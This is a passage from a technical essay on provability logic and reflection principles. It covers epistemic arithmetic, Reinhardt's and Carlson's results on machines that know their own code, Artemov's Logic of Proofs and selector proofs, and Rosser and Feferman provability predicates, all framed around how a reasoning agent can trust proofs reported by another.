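The main objection to EA is that it avoids the paradox by leaving out the means to state it. Pawlowski and Urbaniak (2018), in *Many-Valued Logic of Informal Provability*, consider this a rather serious drawback, since the operator can't consistently be treated as a predicate. They add, in *Informal Provability, First-Order BAT Logic and First Steps Towards a Formal Theory* (2021), that theories of this type severely limit what one can express. In EA one can assert □φ → φ for any particular sentence φ. But one can't say "everything provable is true", or "at least one sentence on this list is provable"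 when the list is given as a set of code numbers, because both require a variable that ranges over sentences.

Because of this limitation, EA cannot prove that PA is consistent, even though it proves □A for every axiom A of PA and also proves ¬□⊥. PA does not prove its own consistency, and EA proves no arithmetical statement that PA doesn't. To derive the consistency of PA, EA would need some link between the arithmetical statement that PA proves φ and the operator statement □φ, and it has none.

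One can add such a link for PA, in the form of axioms Prov(⌜φ⌝) → □φ, and the resulting system is consistent. But one can't add it for the system one ends up with. Let S be any system that includes EA, let Prov_S be its arithmetical provability predicate, and suppose S proves

Prov_S(⌜φ⌝) → □φ

for every φ. Together with □φ → φ this gives Prov_S(⌜φ⌝) → φ, which is the reflection schema for the predicate. Prov_S automatically satisfies necessitation, so by Montague's theorem S is inconsistent. The operator is safe only as long as the agent can't connect it with an arithmetical description of its own proofs. This is hard to guarantee for an agent that can read its own code, since the code amounts to such a description.

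Horsten's direct answer is that there can be good reasons not to make a formal language more expressive. His example is someone who won't treat necessity as a predicate because that would bring in paradoxes for which we have no reasonably satisfactory theory. This is a reason to wait for such a theory, but it doesn't help an agent that needs to reason about its own sentences now.

He also proposed a mixed system, Modal-Epistemic Arithmetic (MEA), which replaces □ with ◇P, where P means "some mathematician has a proof that" and ◇ means "possibly". P obeys the reflection principle Pφ → φ and the introspection principle Pφ → PPφ. ◇ follows the standard modal logic S5, in which what is possible doesn't vary from one possible situation to another. MEA also has the axiom ◇φ → φ for purely arithmetical φ, because a platonist holds that arithmetical facts could not have been different.

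These axioms let one derive reflection for ◇P instead of assuming it. Suppose ◇Pφ. Then in some possible situation a mathematician has a proof of φ, so φ is true in that situation. If φ is arithmetical, or if P occurs in it only as part of ◇P, then φ has the same truth value in every situation, so it is actually true. This last step fails for other sentences. Let ψ be "some mathematician has a proof of χ", where χ is provable but nobody has proved it yet. Someone could have a proof of χ, and would then also have a proof of ψ, so ◇Pψ is true although ψ is false.

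Horsten also used MEA to answer Allen Hazen's objection that EA ignores the anti-realist side of intuitionism. Intuitionists usually take "every number has a successor" to mean only that one could construct a successor for any given number. In EA, reflection turns the translation of that claim into the platonist claim that all the successors exist, apparently by logic alone. In MEA, deriving reflection requires the platonist axiom, so the platonist claim doesn't follow from logic alone. Horsten sums this up as "Platonism In, Platonism Out". Heylen later showed in *Modal-epistemic arithmetic and the problem of quantifying in* that one particular platonist assumption is dispensable, and that the interpretation of EA in MEA is faithful.

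MEA gives a better account of why reflection holds, but ◇ and P are both operators, so MEA, like EA, cannot quantify over sentences. In 2002 Horsten investigated provability as a predicate instead. Pawlowski and Urbaniak complain that such theories start from technical solutions with little philosophical motivation.

### Machines that know they are machines

Work on whether a mind could be a machine has made the predicate objection much more precise. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose argued from Gödel's theorems that the human mind is not a machine. William Reinhardt used the language of EA to find out which versions of the opposing view are consistent.

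In this work a machine is a program that lists sentences, possibly without end, and "the machine knows φ" means only that φ is on the list. The sentences are in the language of EA, where □φ means "the machine knows φ", so they can be about what the machine knows. W_e is the set of numbers that program number e outputs. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) follows Reinhardt in distinguishing three theses. EA can't quantify over sentences, so each thesis has to be a schema with an instance for every formula φ(x).

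- Weak mechanistic thesis: ∃e∀x(□φ(x) ↔ x ∈ W_e). Some program outputs exactly the numbers that the agent knows to have property φ.
- Strong mechanistic thesis: □∃e∀x(□φ(x) ↔ x ∈ W_e). The agent knows that there is such a program.
- Super-strong mechanistic thesis: ∃e□∀x(□φ(x) ↔ x ∈ W_e). There is a particular program that the agent knows to be the right one.

The weak thesis is consistent with EA. Under the theorem reading, □φ holds exactly when EA proves φ, and a program can list everything EA proves.

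Reinhardt showed that the super-strong thesis is inconsistent with EA. The argument uses the sentences "program x never outputs x", one for each number x. If the machine knows its own code, it can work out the number e of a program that outputs exactly those x for which the machine knows this sentence. The program runs the machine and outputs x whenever the machine produces the sentence for x. Let δ be "program e never outputs e". Program e outputs e if and only if the machine knows δ, so □δ is equivalent to ¬δ, and the machine can work this out too.

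1. □(□δ ↔ ¬δ) (knowledge of its code)
2. □(□δ → δ) (knowledge that what it knows is true)
3. □¬□δ (from 1 and 2, by distribution)
4. □δ (from 1 and 3, by distribution)
5. ¬□δ (from 3, by reflection)

Lines 4 and 5 contradict each other. In line 3, the machine derives ¬□δ, because □δ would imply both δ and ¬δ. In line 4, it concludes δ, since δ is equivalent to ¬□δ. Program e provides the self-reference, so δ has the same role as λ even though □ is an operator and nobody has applied the diagonal lemma to it.

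The strong thesis is only slightly weaker, and Reinhardt conjectured that it is consistent with EA. Timothy Carlson proved this in 2000, in *Knowledge, machines, and the consistency of Reinhardt's strong mechanistic thesis*. A machine can know that it is some machine and also know that everything it knows is true. The argument above fails because each program number e has its own sentence δ. The machine knows that some number is the right one, and can even conclude that the corresponding δ is true and unknown to it. But this knowledge again has the form □∃x, not ∃x□, so the machine can't tell which sentence that is and never reaches line 4 for any particular δ.

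Carlson's proof is difficult and relies on deep theorems about the structure of the ordinal numbers. Alexander attributes the difficulty to the machine's knowledge of its own truthfulness. Checking that the machine's beliefs are true requires checking □φ → φ, which is itself one of those beliefs and whose truth depends on whether all the others are true.

### A machine that knows its own code

In *A machine that knows its own code*, Alexander (2013) constructs a machine for which the super-strong thesis holds. It avoids the contradiction because it lacks line 2. □φ → φ is true of this machine for every φ, so it knows only truths, but it doesn't know that it does. In the terms of Alexander's earlier work on necessitation, reflection is a local axiom, meaning that necessitation doesn't apply to it.

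Without line 2, the machine still knows that □δ is equivalent to ¬δ, and we can reason from outside as follows. If the machine knew δ, then δ would be true, since the machine knows only truths. But by the equivalence, δ would also be false. Hence the machine doesn't know δ, and so, by the equivalence again, δ is true. The machine can't reason this way itself, because the argument uses □δ → δ. If it knew that implication, it would get to line 4 and the contradiction would return. The implication is nonetheless true, because □δ is false.

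The machine also lacks many other instances of □φ → φ. Because it knows its code, it knows that □φ is equivalent to an arithmetical statement about its program's output, and it can apply the diagonal lemma to that statement. It also knows distribution and introspection, and it knows □φ whenever it knows φ. Löb's theorem therefore applies, so the machine knows □φ → φ only when it already knows φ. In particular, it can't know that it is consistent.

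The construction has to produce a theory that correctly describes its own list of consequences. It goes like this.

1. For each number n, write down a theory Σ(n). It contains logical truths, PA, distribution and introspection, together with axioms stating that □ agrees with the output of program n. Whenever σ is an axiom of Σ(n), □σ is one too. Reflection is left out.
2. A program can list the consequences of Σ(n), and one can compute the number f(n) of that program from n.
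3. By Kleene's recursion theorem, for some n the programs n and f(n) have the same output. For this n, program n lists exactly the consequences of the theory that describes program n as its own.
4. Interpret □φ over the natural numbers as "Σ(n) implies φ". The axioms about program n are then true because of how n was chosen. Introspection is true because any consequence φ follows from finitely many axioms; □σ is also an axiom for each of these, and distribution then gives □φ.
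5. So every axiom of Σ(n) is true, and everything that follows from them is true. This means that □φ → φ is true for every φ, although these sentences were never among the axioms.

If Σ(n) had included reflection, step 5 would have been circular, and Reinhardt's result implies that no other check could have worked. *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (2011) uses the recursion theorem in the same way for a machine that knows which program lists the sentences it knows.

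A machine that knows only truths, a property Alexander calls factivity, can therefore know exactly which program it is or know that it is factive, but not both. An artificial reasoner may be able to read its own code, so it can't choose to be ignorant of that code the way one can choose an axiom.

Alexander also reports results about several machines that know about each other. If an ordering has no endless descent and a program can list it, then there are machines arranged in that order that all know each other's exact codes, and each also knows the factivity of every machine below it, much as PA₁ contains reflection for PA. If the ordering has an endless descent, no such machines exist, provided they must also know some basic facts about computable ordinals.

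### Reflection without Löb's theorem

EA keeps both reflection and necessitation in full for its operator, so Löb's theorem must fail for it. EA proves □φ → φ for every φ but doesn't prove every φ. Distribution and introspection also hold, so Löb's proof fails because EA lacks the sentence ψ equivalent to □ψ → φ with which the proof begins. EA even refutes an instance of Löb's axiom, □(□⊥ → ⊥) → □⊥, because it proves both □(□⊥ → ⊥) and ¬□⊥.

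None of this affects the arithmetical predicate Prov_EA. EA has a sentence λ equivalent to ¬Prov_EA(⌜λ⌝), which is true and unprovable in EA, and Löb's theorem holds for Prov_EA as it does for provability in PA. An agent that reasons in EA therefore has two notions of provability, one formal and one informal. It has reflection for the informal notion but cannot show in general that its formal proofs count as informal proofs.

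That is a serious gap for machine M. When M's assistant reports a proof of A, M learns Prov_S(⌜A⌝), but to apply EA's reflection axiom, □A → A, it needs □A. M therefore needs Prov_S(⌜A⌝) → □A, which no consistent system containing EA can prove for all its own sentences. Alexander's machine does have this link, because it knows its code and can convert facts about its program's output into facts about □. It could derive □A from the report, but it lacks □A → A.

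## Naming the proof: the Logic of Proofs

In its arithmetical sense, □φ means that some number codes a proof of φ, but it doesn't specify the number. PA can't in general get from □φ to φ. It can do so once someone supplies the number. Write n:φ for Proof(n, ⌜φ⌝), "the number n codes a proof of φ in PA". For every sentence φ and every particular number n, PA proves

n:φ → φ

*Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2026) reports that Gödel suggested this in a 1938 lecture and that Artemov and Strassen proved it independently in 1992. Sergei Artemov's Logic of Proofs turns this fact into a general logic, in which reflection holds for every proof one can name.

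### Why a particular number is enough

Checking whether n codes a proof of φ is a finite calculation, so PA proves either n:φ or ¬n:φ.

- If n codes a proof of φ, then φ is a theorem of PA, and so is every implication that ends in φ.
- If n does not code a proof of φ, PA proves ¬n:φ by carrying out the check, and n:φ → φ follows because its first half is refutable.

The argument doesn't assume that PA is sound, or even consistent. But it produces a separate theorem for each n, whereas proving reflection for φ requires a single proof of ∀p(p:φ → φ), which is equivalent to □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, PA has such a proof only if it proves φ. When φ is 0=1, for example, the separate theorems are "0 does not code a proof of 0=1", "1 does not code a proof of 0=1", and so on. The general statement, that no number codes a proof of 0=1, is the consistency of PA.

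Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, explains the gap using nonstandard models, which satisfy all the axioms of PA but contain elements besides 0, 1, 2 and so on. In some of these models, an extra element satisfies the formula "x codes a proof of 0=1", although no ordinary number does. The separate theorems concern only ordinary numbers, so they don't exclude this element.

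PA can still carry out the case split in general terms. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby 2025) notes that PA proves ∀p □(p:φ → φ), which means that each separate implication has a proof. To get the general statement, PA would have to infer from this that all the implications are true, which is a case of uniform reflection.

### The axioms

The Logic of Proofs (LP) replaces □ with proof terms. Artemov (1996), in *Proof Realization of Intuitionistic and Modal Logics*, reads t:φ as "t is a proof of φ". Variables stand for arbitrary proofs, and constants stand for proofs of axioms. Three operations build longer terms from these. LP has the propositional tautologies, modus ponens and the following axioms.

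| Principle | Axiom of LP | Counterpart in S4 |
|---|---|---|
| Application | s:(φ → ψ) → (t:φ → (s·t):ψ) | distribution |
| Proof checking | t:φ → !t:(t:φ) | introspection |
| Explicit reflection | t:φ → φ | reflection |
| Sum | s:φ → (s+t):φ, and t:φ → (s+t):φ | none needed |

The term s·t stands for the proof that results from applying modus ponens to what s and t prove. If t proves φ, then !t stands for a proof that it does, obtained by writing out the check of t. The sum s+t combines s and t into one proof of everything either proves. A proof can therefore have several conclusions, for example if every line of a derivation counts as something it proves.

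LP also has a rule that lets one write c:A for any axiom A and constant c. It follows that every theorem has a proof term, because axioms have constants, c:A has the term !c, and application combines the terms for the two premises of each modus ponens step. This result takes the place of necessitation. If φ is a theorem, so is s:φ for some term s, but s depends on the proof of φ.

Sum is necessary because one may not know which of two proofs is available. S4 proves □φ ∨ □ψ → □(φ ∨ ψ). In LP, let a be a constant for φ → (φ ∨ ψ) and b a constant for ψ → (φ ∨ ψ). If x proves φ, then a·x proves φ ∨ ψ, and if y proves ψ, then b·y does. The term a·x + b·y works in both cases, so LP proves

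x:φ ∨ y:ψ → (a·x + b·y):(φ ∨ ψ)

The realization theorem generalises this example. For every theorem of S4, one can replace each □ with a suitable proof term and obtain a theorem of LP. Conversely, replacing every term in a theorem of LP with □ gives a theorem of S4. Artemov's *Explicit Provability and Constructive Semantics* (2001) therefore calls S4 the forgetful projection of LP.

LP also has an exact interpretation in arithmetic. An interpretation assigns an arithmetical sentence to each letter, the code number of a proof to each variable and constant, and a computable function on proofs to each of the three operations. The formula t:φ becomes the arithmetical statement that t codes a proof of φ. By the arithmetical completeness theorem, LP proves a formula if and only if PA proves it under every interpretation in which each constant codes a proof of the axioms assigned to it.

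Together, the two theorems explain what □ means in S4, a question Gödel left open in 1933. The formula □φ stands for t:φ with the term t left out. *On Two Models of Provability* (2012) notes that Gödel proposed explicit proofs for this purpose in his 1938 lecture but did not give a complete set of principles. By the time the lecture was published in 1995, the Logic of Proofs already had an axiomatisation and completeness theorems.

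*On Logic of Formal Provability and Explicit Proofs* combines LP with GL in a single system, GLA, which is likewise sound and complete for arithmetic. In GLA, t:φ → φ is a theorem for every φ, but □φ → φ is not.

### A sentence that denies having a particular proof

No formula of LP can contain itself, but for any particular proof t, the diagonal lemma for PA gives a sentence λ equivalent to ¬t:λ. Montague's argument then goes as follows.

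1. λ ↔ ¬t:λ (diagonal lemma)
2. t:λ → λ (explicit reflection)
3. t:λ → ¬t:λ (from 1 and 2)
4. ¬t:λ (from 3, by contraction)
5. λ (from 1 and 4)
6. s:λ (from 5, for some term s)

Lines 4 and 6 contradict each other only if s and t are the same proof. If c proves line 1, r proves line 2, and a proves the tautology that lines 1 and 2 together imply λ, then s is (a·c)·r. So λ is true, and (a·c)·r proves it but t does not.

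This is unsurprising under the usual coding, because λ contains a numeral for t, so any proof in which λ appears has a larger code number than t. A more informative construction of Gadsby's uses a sentence γ equivalent to "no number up to N codes a proof of γ", where N may be an enormous number with a short description. PA can settle γ by a finite calculation. If γ were false, some number up to N would code a proof of it, and PA would both prove and refute γ. So if PA is consistent, γ is true and PA proves it, but only by proofs with code numbers above N. An agent that considers only proofs up to a fixed size therefore misses some sentences that have longer proofs.

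Löb's proof fails at the same step as Montague's. Let ψ be equivalent to t:ψ → φ. Explicit reflection gives t:ψ → ψ, which yields t:ψ → φ by the equivalence and contraction, so ψ is a theorem. The next step in Löb's proof is to infer t:ψ by necessitation, and then φ. But LP gives only s:ψ for some other s, so φ doesn't follow. Löb's theorem therefore fails for explicit proofs, though it still holds for the arithmetical □.

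### Bringing back "some proof exists"

LP can't express that φ has a proof, because it has no quantifiers over proofs. If one adds them, □φ can be defined as ∃x(x:φ). The axiom x:φ → φ then gives ∃x(x:φ) → φ by ordinary quantifier logic, so the full reflection schema returns. If there is also a sentence λ equivalent to ¬∃x(x:λ), Montague's contradiction returns too, unless necessitation fails.

*Montague's Paradox, Informal Provability, and Explicit Modal Logic* (Dean 2014) uses a system of this kind to argue that necessitation should fail. It continues the work of Dean's dissertation, *Epistemic paradox and explicit modal logic* (2010), which treats the Knower paradox in a modified form of Melvin Fitting's Quantified Logic of Proofs. The 2014 paper breaks necessitation down into several principles about how reasoning about proofs can itself become a proof. Dean argues that one of them, about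 how quantifiers over proofs interact with "x is a proof of φ", is intuitively invalid. He therefore rejects unrestricted necessitation, which includes this principle.

Arithmetic shows how a principle of this sort can fail. The derivation of λ uses the general statement ∀x(x:λ → λ), so a proof of λ must include a proof of that statement. For each x there is a proof of x:λ → λ, but it doesn't follow that one proof covers every x, and in PA, as we have seen, none does. This is a reason, independent of the paradox, to restrict necessitation.

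However, restricting the rule doesn't help if one adds □(□λ → λ) as an axiom. Reinhardt's argument about a machine that knows its own code then works for λ as it did for δ, without applying necessitation to λ. The objection to the rule applies equally to the axiom, which also requires that a single proof of the general statement exist. But an agent that follows Dean here has to accept □λ → λ while denying that it is provable, much like an agent for which reflection is only a local axiom.

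### Selector proofs and the consistency of PA

PA can prove that each sentence in a series has a proof without proving the corresponding general statement. Artemov argues that such a result can still count as a proof of the series. Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, defines a selector proof of a series F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on as a pair consisting of

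- a selector, a computable function s that turns each number n into a PA-proof of Fₙ;
- a verifier, a PA-proof of ∀x(s(x):Fₓ), which states that the selector always works.

Mathematicians already reason this way. For example, they say that PA proves the principle of complete induction, although the principle is a schema with one sentence for each formula. The textbook proof shows how to derive any given instance.

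Artemov applies the definition to the series of sentences ¬n:⊥, each of which means that n does not code a proof of a contradiction. Given a derivation D, the selector constructs a proof as follows.

1. Find an upper bound k on the logical complexity of the formulas in D.
2. Define truth for formulas up to complexity k, which Tarski's theorem allows because the definition doesn't cover all arithmetical sentences.
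3. Show that the axioms in D are true in this sense and that the rules preserve truth, so every line of D is true.
4. Since 0=1 is not true, conclude that it is not a line of D.

PA can verify that this works for every D, so it proves ∀x(s(x):¬x:⊥). By Gödel's second theorem, it still doesn't prove ∀x ¬x:⊥, the usual consistency sentence Con(PA). Artemov claims that the series expresses what David Hilbert meant by consistency when he asked for consistency proofs, because it is about actual finite derivations. In *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency* (2025), Artemov argues that Con(PA) is stronger because it also applies to the extra elements of nonstandard models. On this view, PA proves its own consistency.

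Critics reply that PA has proved a different statement. When the first version appeared in 2019, Chow wrote on a logicians' mailing list, in *Forward: Provability of Consistency* (2019), that it replaced Con(PA) with a weaker schema, a long-familiar kind of move. On the same list, Heck pointed out in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* (2019) that a weak fragment of PA proves the corresponding statement about every theory that includes Robinson arithmetic, even the inconsistent PA + 0=1. For any n, such a theory proves that n does not code a proof of a contradiction in the theory. If n does code one, the theory proves everything, and if it doesn't, the theory can prove this by calculation.

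Artemov answered that he had introduced one notion only for contrast, and that Heck had mistaken it for Artemov's proposal. Heck responded that Artemov's proof is an informal argument for an informal version of the same weak statement.

Artemov accepts that the case split gives a selector satisfying the formal definition, but calls the proofs it would produce from a contradiction fake. He therefore also requires an informal judgement that the selector comes from a genuine argument for consistency. He says the standard view needs a similar judgement, because PA proves some contrived formulas that look like consistency statements, so one must explain why Con(PA) is the right formula. Grobner builds the requirement into the definition by making the selector extract the finitely many axioms D uses and prove them consistent, and then extends the result to ZF set theory.

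Gadsby proved that if PA can decide F(n) by calculation for each n, then PA proves ∀x □F(x) exactly when it proves Con(PA) → ∀x F(x). For the consistency series, the second formula is Con(PA) → Con(PA), which is trivial. So any evidence for consistency has to come from the informal argument about truth rather than from the formal statement alone, and someone who doubts PA will probably doubt that argument as well. Artemov himself says that the value of such a proof depends on how much one trusts the theory. The method is also limited, since PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA), as Kurahashi and Sinclaire noticed independently.

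Whichever side is right about the meaning of "consistency", Grobner notes that selector proofs do not yield □A → A.

### What M gains

Suppose machine M reasons in PA and M′ gives it a proof of A with code number n. M can check n:A and then use n:A → A to infer A. This saves little work, because M still has to check every line, which it could do without LP, and the case split derives n:A → A from that same proof. Explicit reflection is more useful under an assumption. If M has established A ∨ n:A for a particular n, it can infer A, but it still can't infer A from A ∨ □A.

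M can't get around this by naming the proof with a description, such as "the smallest number that codes a proof of A, or 0 if there is none". PA proves that exactly one number fits this description, and that this number codes a proof of A if and only if □A. Reflection for the described number would therefore be equivalent to the original schema. M has to be able to calculate which number it is referring to, and for "the proof that M′ found" this may mean repeating the search.

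Explicit reflection also doesn't help when M has a short proof n that A is provable but A's own proof is astronomically long. Gadsby cites Elena Nogina's result that PA proves n:□A → A for every particular n, assuming that PA proves no false statements of the form "a proof exists". If n proves □A, the argument for this implication uses A's own proof, which M can't write out. Gadsby also shows that PA can't prove in general that all these implications are provable.

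Selector proofs matter when M needs "for every n, A(n)" but can prove only that each instance is provable. M could treat a selector proof as sufficient. For properties that PA can decide by calculation, Gadsby's theorem implies that this would let M accept exactly the general statements that follow from PA + Con(PA). M would in effect be adding the consistency of PA as an axiom.

M gains more from knowing which axioms the proof uses. For any finite list W of PA's axioms, PA proves the reflection schema for provability from W. If M designed M′ to use only axioms from W, M can infer A from the report alone, however long the proof is. But no finite list of axioms yields all the theorems of PA, so M′ will miss some proofs that M could have accepted.

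## Building consistency, truth or a margin of error into provability

A fixed list of axioms leaves out some of PA's theorems. Another approach keeps all the theorems but redefines "provable" so that all or part of the reflection schema follows from the definition. Let Prov be ordinary provability in PA, Con(PA) the usual consistency sentence, and □ whichever notion replaces Prov. The natural starting point is the schema's smallest instance, □⊥ → ⊥, which expresses consistency.

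The most direct approach is to define □φ as "PA is consistent and proves φ", or Con(PA) ∧ Prov(⌜φ⌝). PA then proves ¬□⊥ immediately. But since □φ includes Con(PA), PA can't prove □φ for any φ, not even 0=0, so necessitation fails for every theorem. To keep necessitation, the definition needs a consistency test that PA can carry out for each of its own proofs.

### Disqualifying certain proofs

Andrzej Mostowski proposed a very simple test. Kurahashi (2019), in *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem*, gives the predicate as

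∃p(Proof(p, x) ∧ ¬Proof(p, ⌜0=1⌝))

If a proof counts as proving only its last line, the extra clause removes just 0=1 from the provable sentences, so PA trivially proves ¬□(0=1). Necessitation and introspection still hold, but distribution fails. If it held, □(0=0 → 0=1) and □(0=0) would give □(0=1), which PA refutes. PA could then prove that 0=0 → 0=1 has no proof, which is equivalent to Con(PA).

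This is little more than a trick, because it excludes only the sentence 0=1. PA still can't prove ¬□(0=2). Since λ is a different sentence from 0=1, □λ is equivalent to Prov(⌜λ⌝), and λ is still equivalent to Con(PA).

J. Barkley Rosser's test is better. A proof of φ counts only if no proof of ¬φ has the same or a smaller code number:

∃p(Proof(p, ⌜φ⌝) ∧ ∀q ≤ p ¬Proof(q, ⌜¬φ⌝))

Suppose PA refutes φ, and n codes a proof of ¬φ. A proof of φ then counts only if its code is below n. There are finitely many numbers below n, and PA proves that none of them codes a proof of φ, so it proves ¬□φ. Löb's theorem fails for this predicate, since PA proves □⊥ → ⊥ but not ⊥.

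PA proves □φ → φ for every φ that it can decide. If PA proves φ, the implication is trivial, and if PA refutes φ, it also refutes □φ. However, machine M can get these instances only by first proving or refuting φ, and then it no longer needs them.

λ is not among the sentences PA can decide. PA doesn't prove it, for the same reason as with Prov. If PA proved ¬λ, it would prove ¬□λ by the argument above, and therefore λ. Rosser introduced his idea to strengthen Gödel's first incompleteness theorem in this way. To show that PA doesn't refute λ, one needs only PA's consistency, whereas for Gödel's original sentence one needs a stronger assumption.

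Since PA proves ¬□⊥, Gödel's second theorem implies that a Rosser predicate must lack distribution or introspection. Which of these it lacks depends on the order of the proofs. The order doesn't affect which sentences are provable, because PA is consistent and so never proves both φ and ¬φ. But PA can't prove that it is consistent. If it were inconsistent, every sentence would have a proof, and the order would determine whether φ or ¬φ is proved first. David Guaspari and Robert Solovay found orderings for which both principles fail. Toshiyasu Arai found one that keeps distribution and another that keeps introspection.

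Kurahashi (2018), in *Rosser provability and normal modal logics*, constructs an ordering that keeps distribution. The list follows PA's usual proofs until a certain sign of inconsistency appears. After that it includes every sentence, ordered so that □ holds for a sentence exactly when the sentence follows by truth tables from a certain satisfiable set. Distribution holds because the consequences of such a set are closed under modus ponens. Since PA is consistent, the sign never appears and the list always follows PA's usual proofs. The logic of this predicate is exactly KD, which is the basic modal logic K (tautologies, modus ponens, necessitation and distribution) plus the axiom ¬□⊥.

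Other provability predicates keep introspection instead. *Modal logical aspects of provability predicates and consistency statements* (Kogure and Kurahashi, 2025) surveys which combinations of principles are possible. If □ satisfies introspection and PA proves, for every φ, that □φ and □¬φ don't both hold, then there are two sentences that PA proves equivalent without proving that □ holds for one exactly when it holds for the other, so an agent with such a predicate would have to pay attention to how its theorems are worded.

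### Proofs from consistent axioms

Feferman's predicate, mentioned earlier as an example without introspection, tests axioms instead of individual proofs. *Extensional Independence* (2025) describes the rule as allowing the use of an axiom if it and the axioms listed before it are consistent. Smoryński's version is easier to work with. Let IΣₙ be PA with induction restricted to formulas of complexity at most n, where complexity roughly counts alternations between "for all" and "there is". These systems grow stronger with n, and together they make up PA. Kurahashi (2022), in *The provability logic of all provability predicates*, gives a formula for the predicate that amounts to

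∃n(IΣₙ proves x, and IΣₙ does not prove 0=1)

The principles it satisfies are easy to verify.

- Necessitation: a proof in PA uses finitely many axioms, so some IΣₙ contains them all. Mostowski showed in 1952 that PA proves the consistency of each of its finite parts, and it follows that PA proves each particular IΣₙ consistent. If PA proves φ, it can therefore prove □φ.
- Distribution: suppose a consistent IΣₘ proves φ → ψ and a consistent IΣₙ proves φ. The stronger of the two systems proves both, and therefore ψ.
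- Consistency: □(0=1) would mean that some IΣₙ proves 0=1 and also does not prove it, so PA refutes it.

So Löb's theorem also fails for Feferman's predicate. Introspection must fail too, and we can show that it already fails for λ. Suppose that PA proved introspection for λ.

1. □λ → □□λ (introspection)
2. □λ → □¬λ (from 1, because □λ is equivalent to ¬λ)
3. □λ → □⊥ (from 2, by distribution)
4. ¬□λ (from 3, because PA proves ¬□⊥)
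5. λ (from 4)
6. □λ (from 5, by necessitation)

Lines 4 and 6 contradict each other. The same argument applies to Kurahashi's Rosser predicate with distribution.

Unlike Prov(⌜φ⌝), □φ includes the claim that some IΣₙ is consistent, which no finite calculation establishes. PA proves the consistency of each particular IΣₙ, but it can't prove in general that whenever IΣₙ is consistent, some consistent system in the series proves that IΣₙ is consistent.

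*Feferman Interpretability* (2024) notes that Feferman's predicate still applies to the same sentences as Prov and differs only in what PA can prove about it. In *My route to arithmetization*, Feferman recalls wanting to know which definitions of an axiom system make Gödel's second theorem true. One proposal was to allow any formula that correctly classifies each sentence as an axiom or not. His predicate was a counterexample, though he later thought its real value lay in the results it gave about interpreting one theory in another.

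He also noticed, after 1960, that the counterexample depends on the full strength of PA. If some fixed finite part of PA can prove, for each axiom, that the axiom fits the definition, then PA can't prove consistency under that definition. This result doesn't apply to Feferman's definition, because proving that an axiom fits it means proving that the axiom and those before it are consistent, which requires more and more of PA further down the list.

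Volodya Shavrukov determined the exact logic of Smoryński's version. It is KD with one more axiom:

□A → □((□B → B) ∨ □A)

If A is provable, then so is the disjunction "reflection holds for B, or A is provable". Roughly, if a consistent IΣₙ proves A, it can prove this disjunction by cases. If IΣₙ is consistent, □A holds. If it isn't, □B can hold only because a weaker system in the series proves B, and IΣₙ can prove reflection for B in those weaker systems. The exact logic of Feferman's original predicate was still unknown when Kurahashi wrote in 2018.

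### Consistency is not soundness

Mostowski, Rosser and Feferman all kept necessitation, which □ must satisfy to be a provability predicate for PA. Kurahashi proved in his 2022 paper that the modal formulas that hold for every such predicate are exactly the theorems of N, a logic whose only axioms are the tautologies and whose only rules are modus ponens and necessitation.

Montague's theorem assumes only necessitation, so it applies to every provability predicate with that property. A theory may prove the consistency statement built from such a predicate, but the predicate can never satisfy the full reflection schema. In Kogure and Kurahashi's modal version of the theorem, no logic that contains KT (K plus the reflection axiom) is the logic of a provability predicate.

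Proving consistency is much weaker than proving reflection because a consistent system can still prove falsehoods. For example, the system PA + ¬Con(PA) adds to PA the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. By Gödel's second theorem, PA can't refute this axiom, so the system is consistent. An agent that reasoned in it would never derive a contradiction but would believe something false about arithmetic.

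Suppose M uses Feferman's predicate, or a Rosser predicate with distribution. From □A it can infer ¬□¬A, so it knows that A and ¬A are not both provable in the new sense, but it still can't infer A. The assistant's report also establishes only Prov(⌜A⌝), not □A. To get from Prov(⌜A⌝) to □A, M needs a reason to think that PA is consistent, or at least that the axioms used in the proof are. If M knows which axioms the proof used, it can prove them consistent, but then ordinary reflection for those axioms gives it A without the new predicate.

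### Consistency as a hypothesis

One could call these predicates "conditional provability", meaning provability on condition of consistency. The survey of provability logics in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doesn't list a logic of that name, and the phrase could also describe something simpler. Instead of building a consistency test into the definition, one can take consistency as a hypothesis and define □φ as

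Prov(⌜Con(PA) → φ⌝)

This means that φ follows in PA from the assumption that PA is consistent. By the deduction theorem, which lets one move an assumption of a proof into the statement proved, PA proves Con(PA) → φ exactly when PA + Con(PA), the system with Con(PA) as an extra axiom, proves φ. PA can prove this equivalence too, much as it proves the formalised deduction theorem for finite sets of axioms in *A note on derivability conditions*.

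So □ is ordinary provability in a slightly stronger system. It satisfies necessitation, distribution and introspection, and Löb's theorem applies to it. In particular, PA + Con(PA) can't prove ¬□⊥, which expresses its own consistency. One could add ¬□⊥ as a further hypothesis, but the resulting system couldn't prove its own consistency either, so the regress of stronger systems would continue.

The hypothesis does give M some instances of reflection for PA. Let φ be "for every n, F(n)", where PA can check F(n) by calculation for each n. An example is "this program never outputs a forbidden command". If φ were false, PA could verify a counterexample and so refute φ. If PA also proved φ, it would be inconsistent. PA + Con(PA) can carry out this argument, so it proves Prov(⌜φ⌝) → φ for every φ of this form.

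For other sentences, consistency may not be enough. In PA + Con(PA), for example, the reflection instance for ¬Con(PA) is equivalent to the claim that PA doesn't prove ¬Con(PA). This claim is equivalent to the consistency of PA + Con(PA), so the system can't prove it.

### Provable and true

If a consistency test isn't enough, one can put truth itself into the definition. Let □φ be

φ ∧ Prov(⌜φ⌝)

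Reflection now holds for every φ, because φ is one conjunct of □φ. Necessitation, distribution and introspection follow from the corresponding facts about Prov. Löb's theorem fails for □, since PA proves □φ → φ for every φ but does not prove every φ.

The modal logic of this notion is Grz, named after Andrzej Grzegorczyk. It consists of S4 and the axiom

□(□(φ → □φ) → φ) → φ

Grz proves exactly those modal formulas whose translations PA always proves when the box is read as this notion, just as GL does when the box is read as Prov. Adding an arrow from every world to itself, as reflection requires, turns a model of GL into a model of Grz.

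Montague's theorem doesn't apply because this □ isn't a predicate. For each φ, □φ is the sentence φ ∧ Prov(⌜φ⌝), but a single formula defining □ for a variable x would have to contain "x is true", and by Tarski's theorem no arithmetical formula expresses that. The diagonal lemma needs such a formula, so it can't be applied to □.

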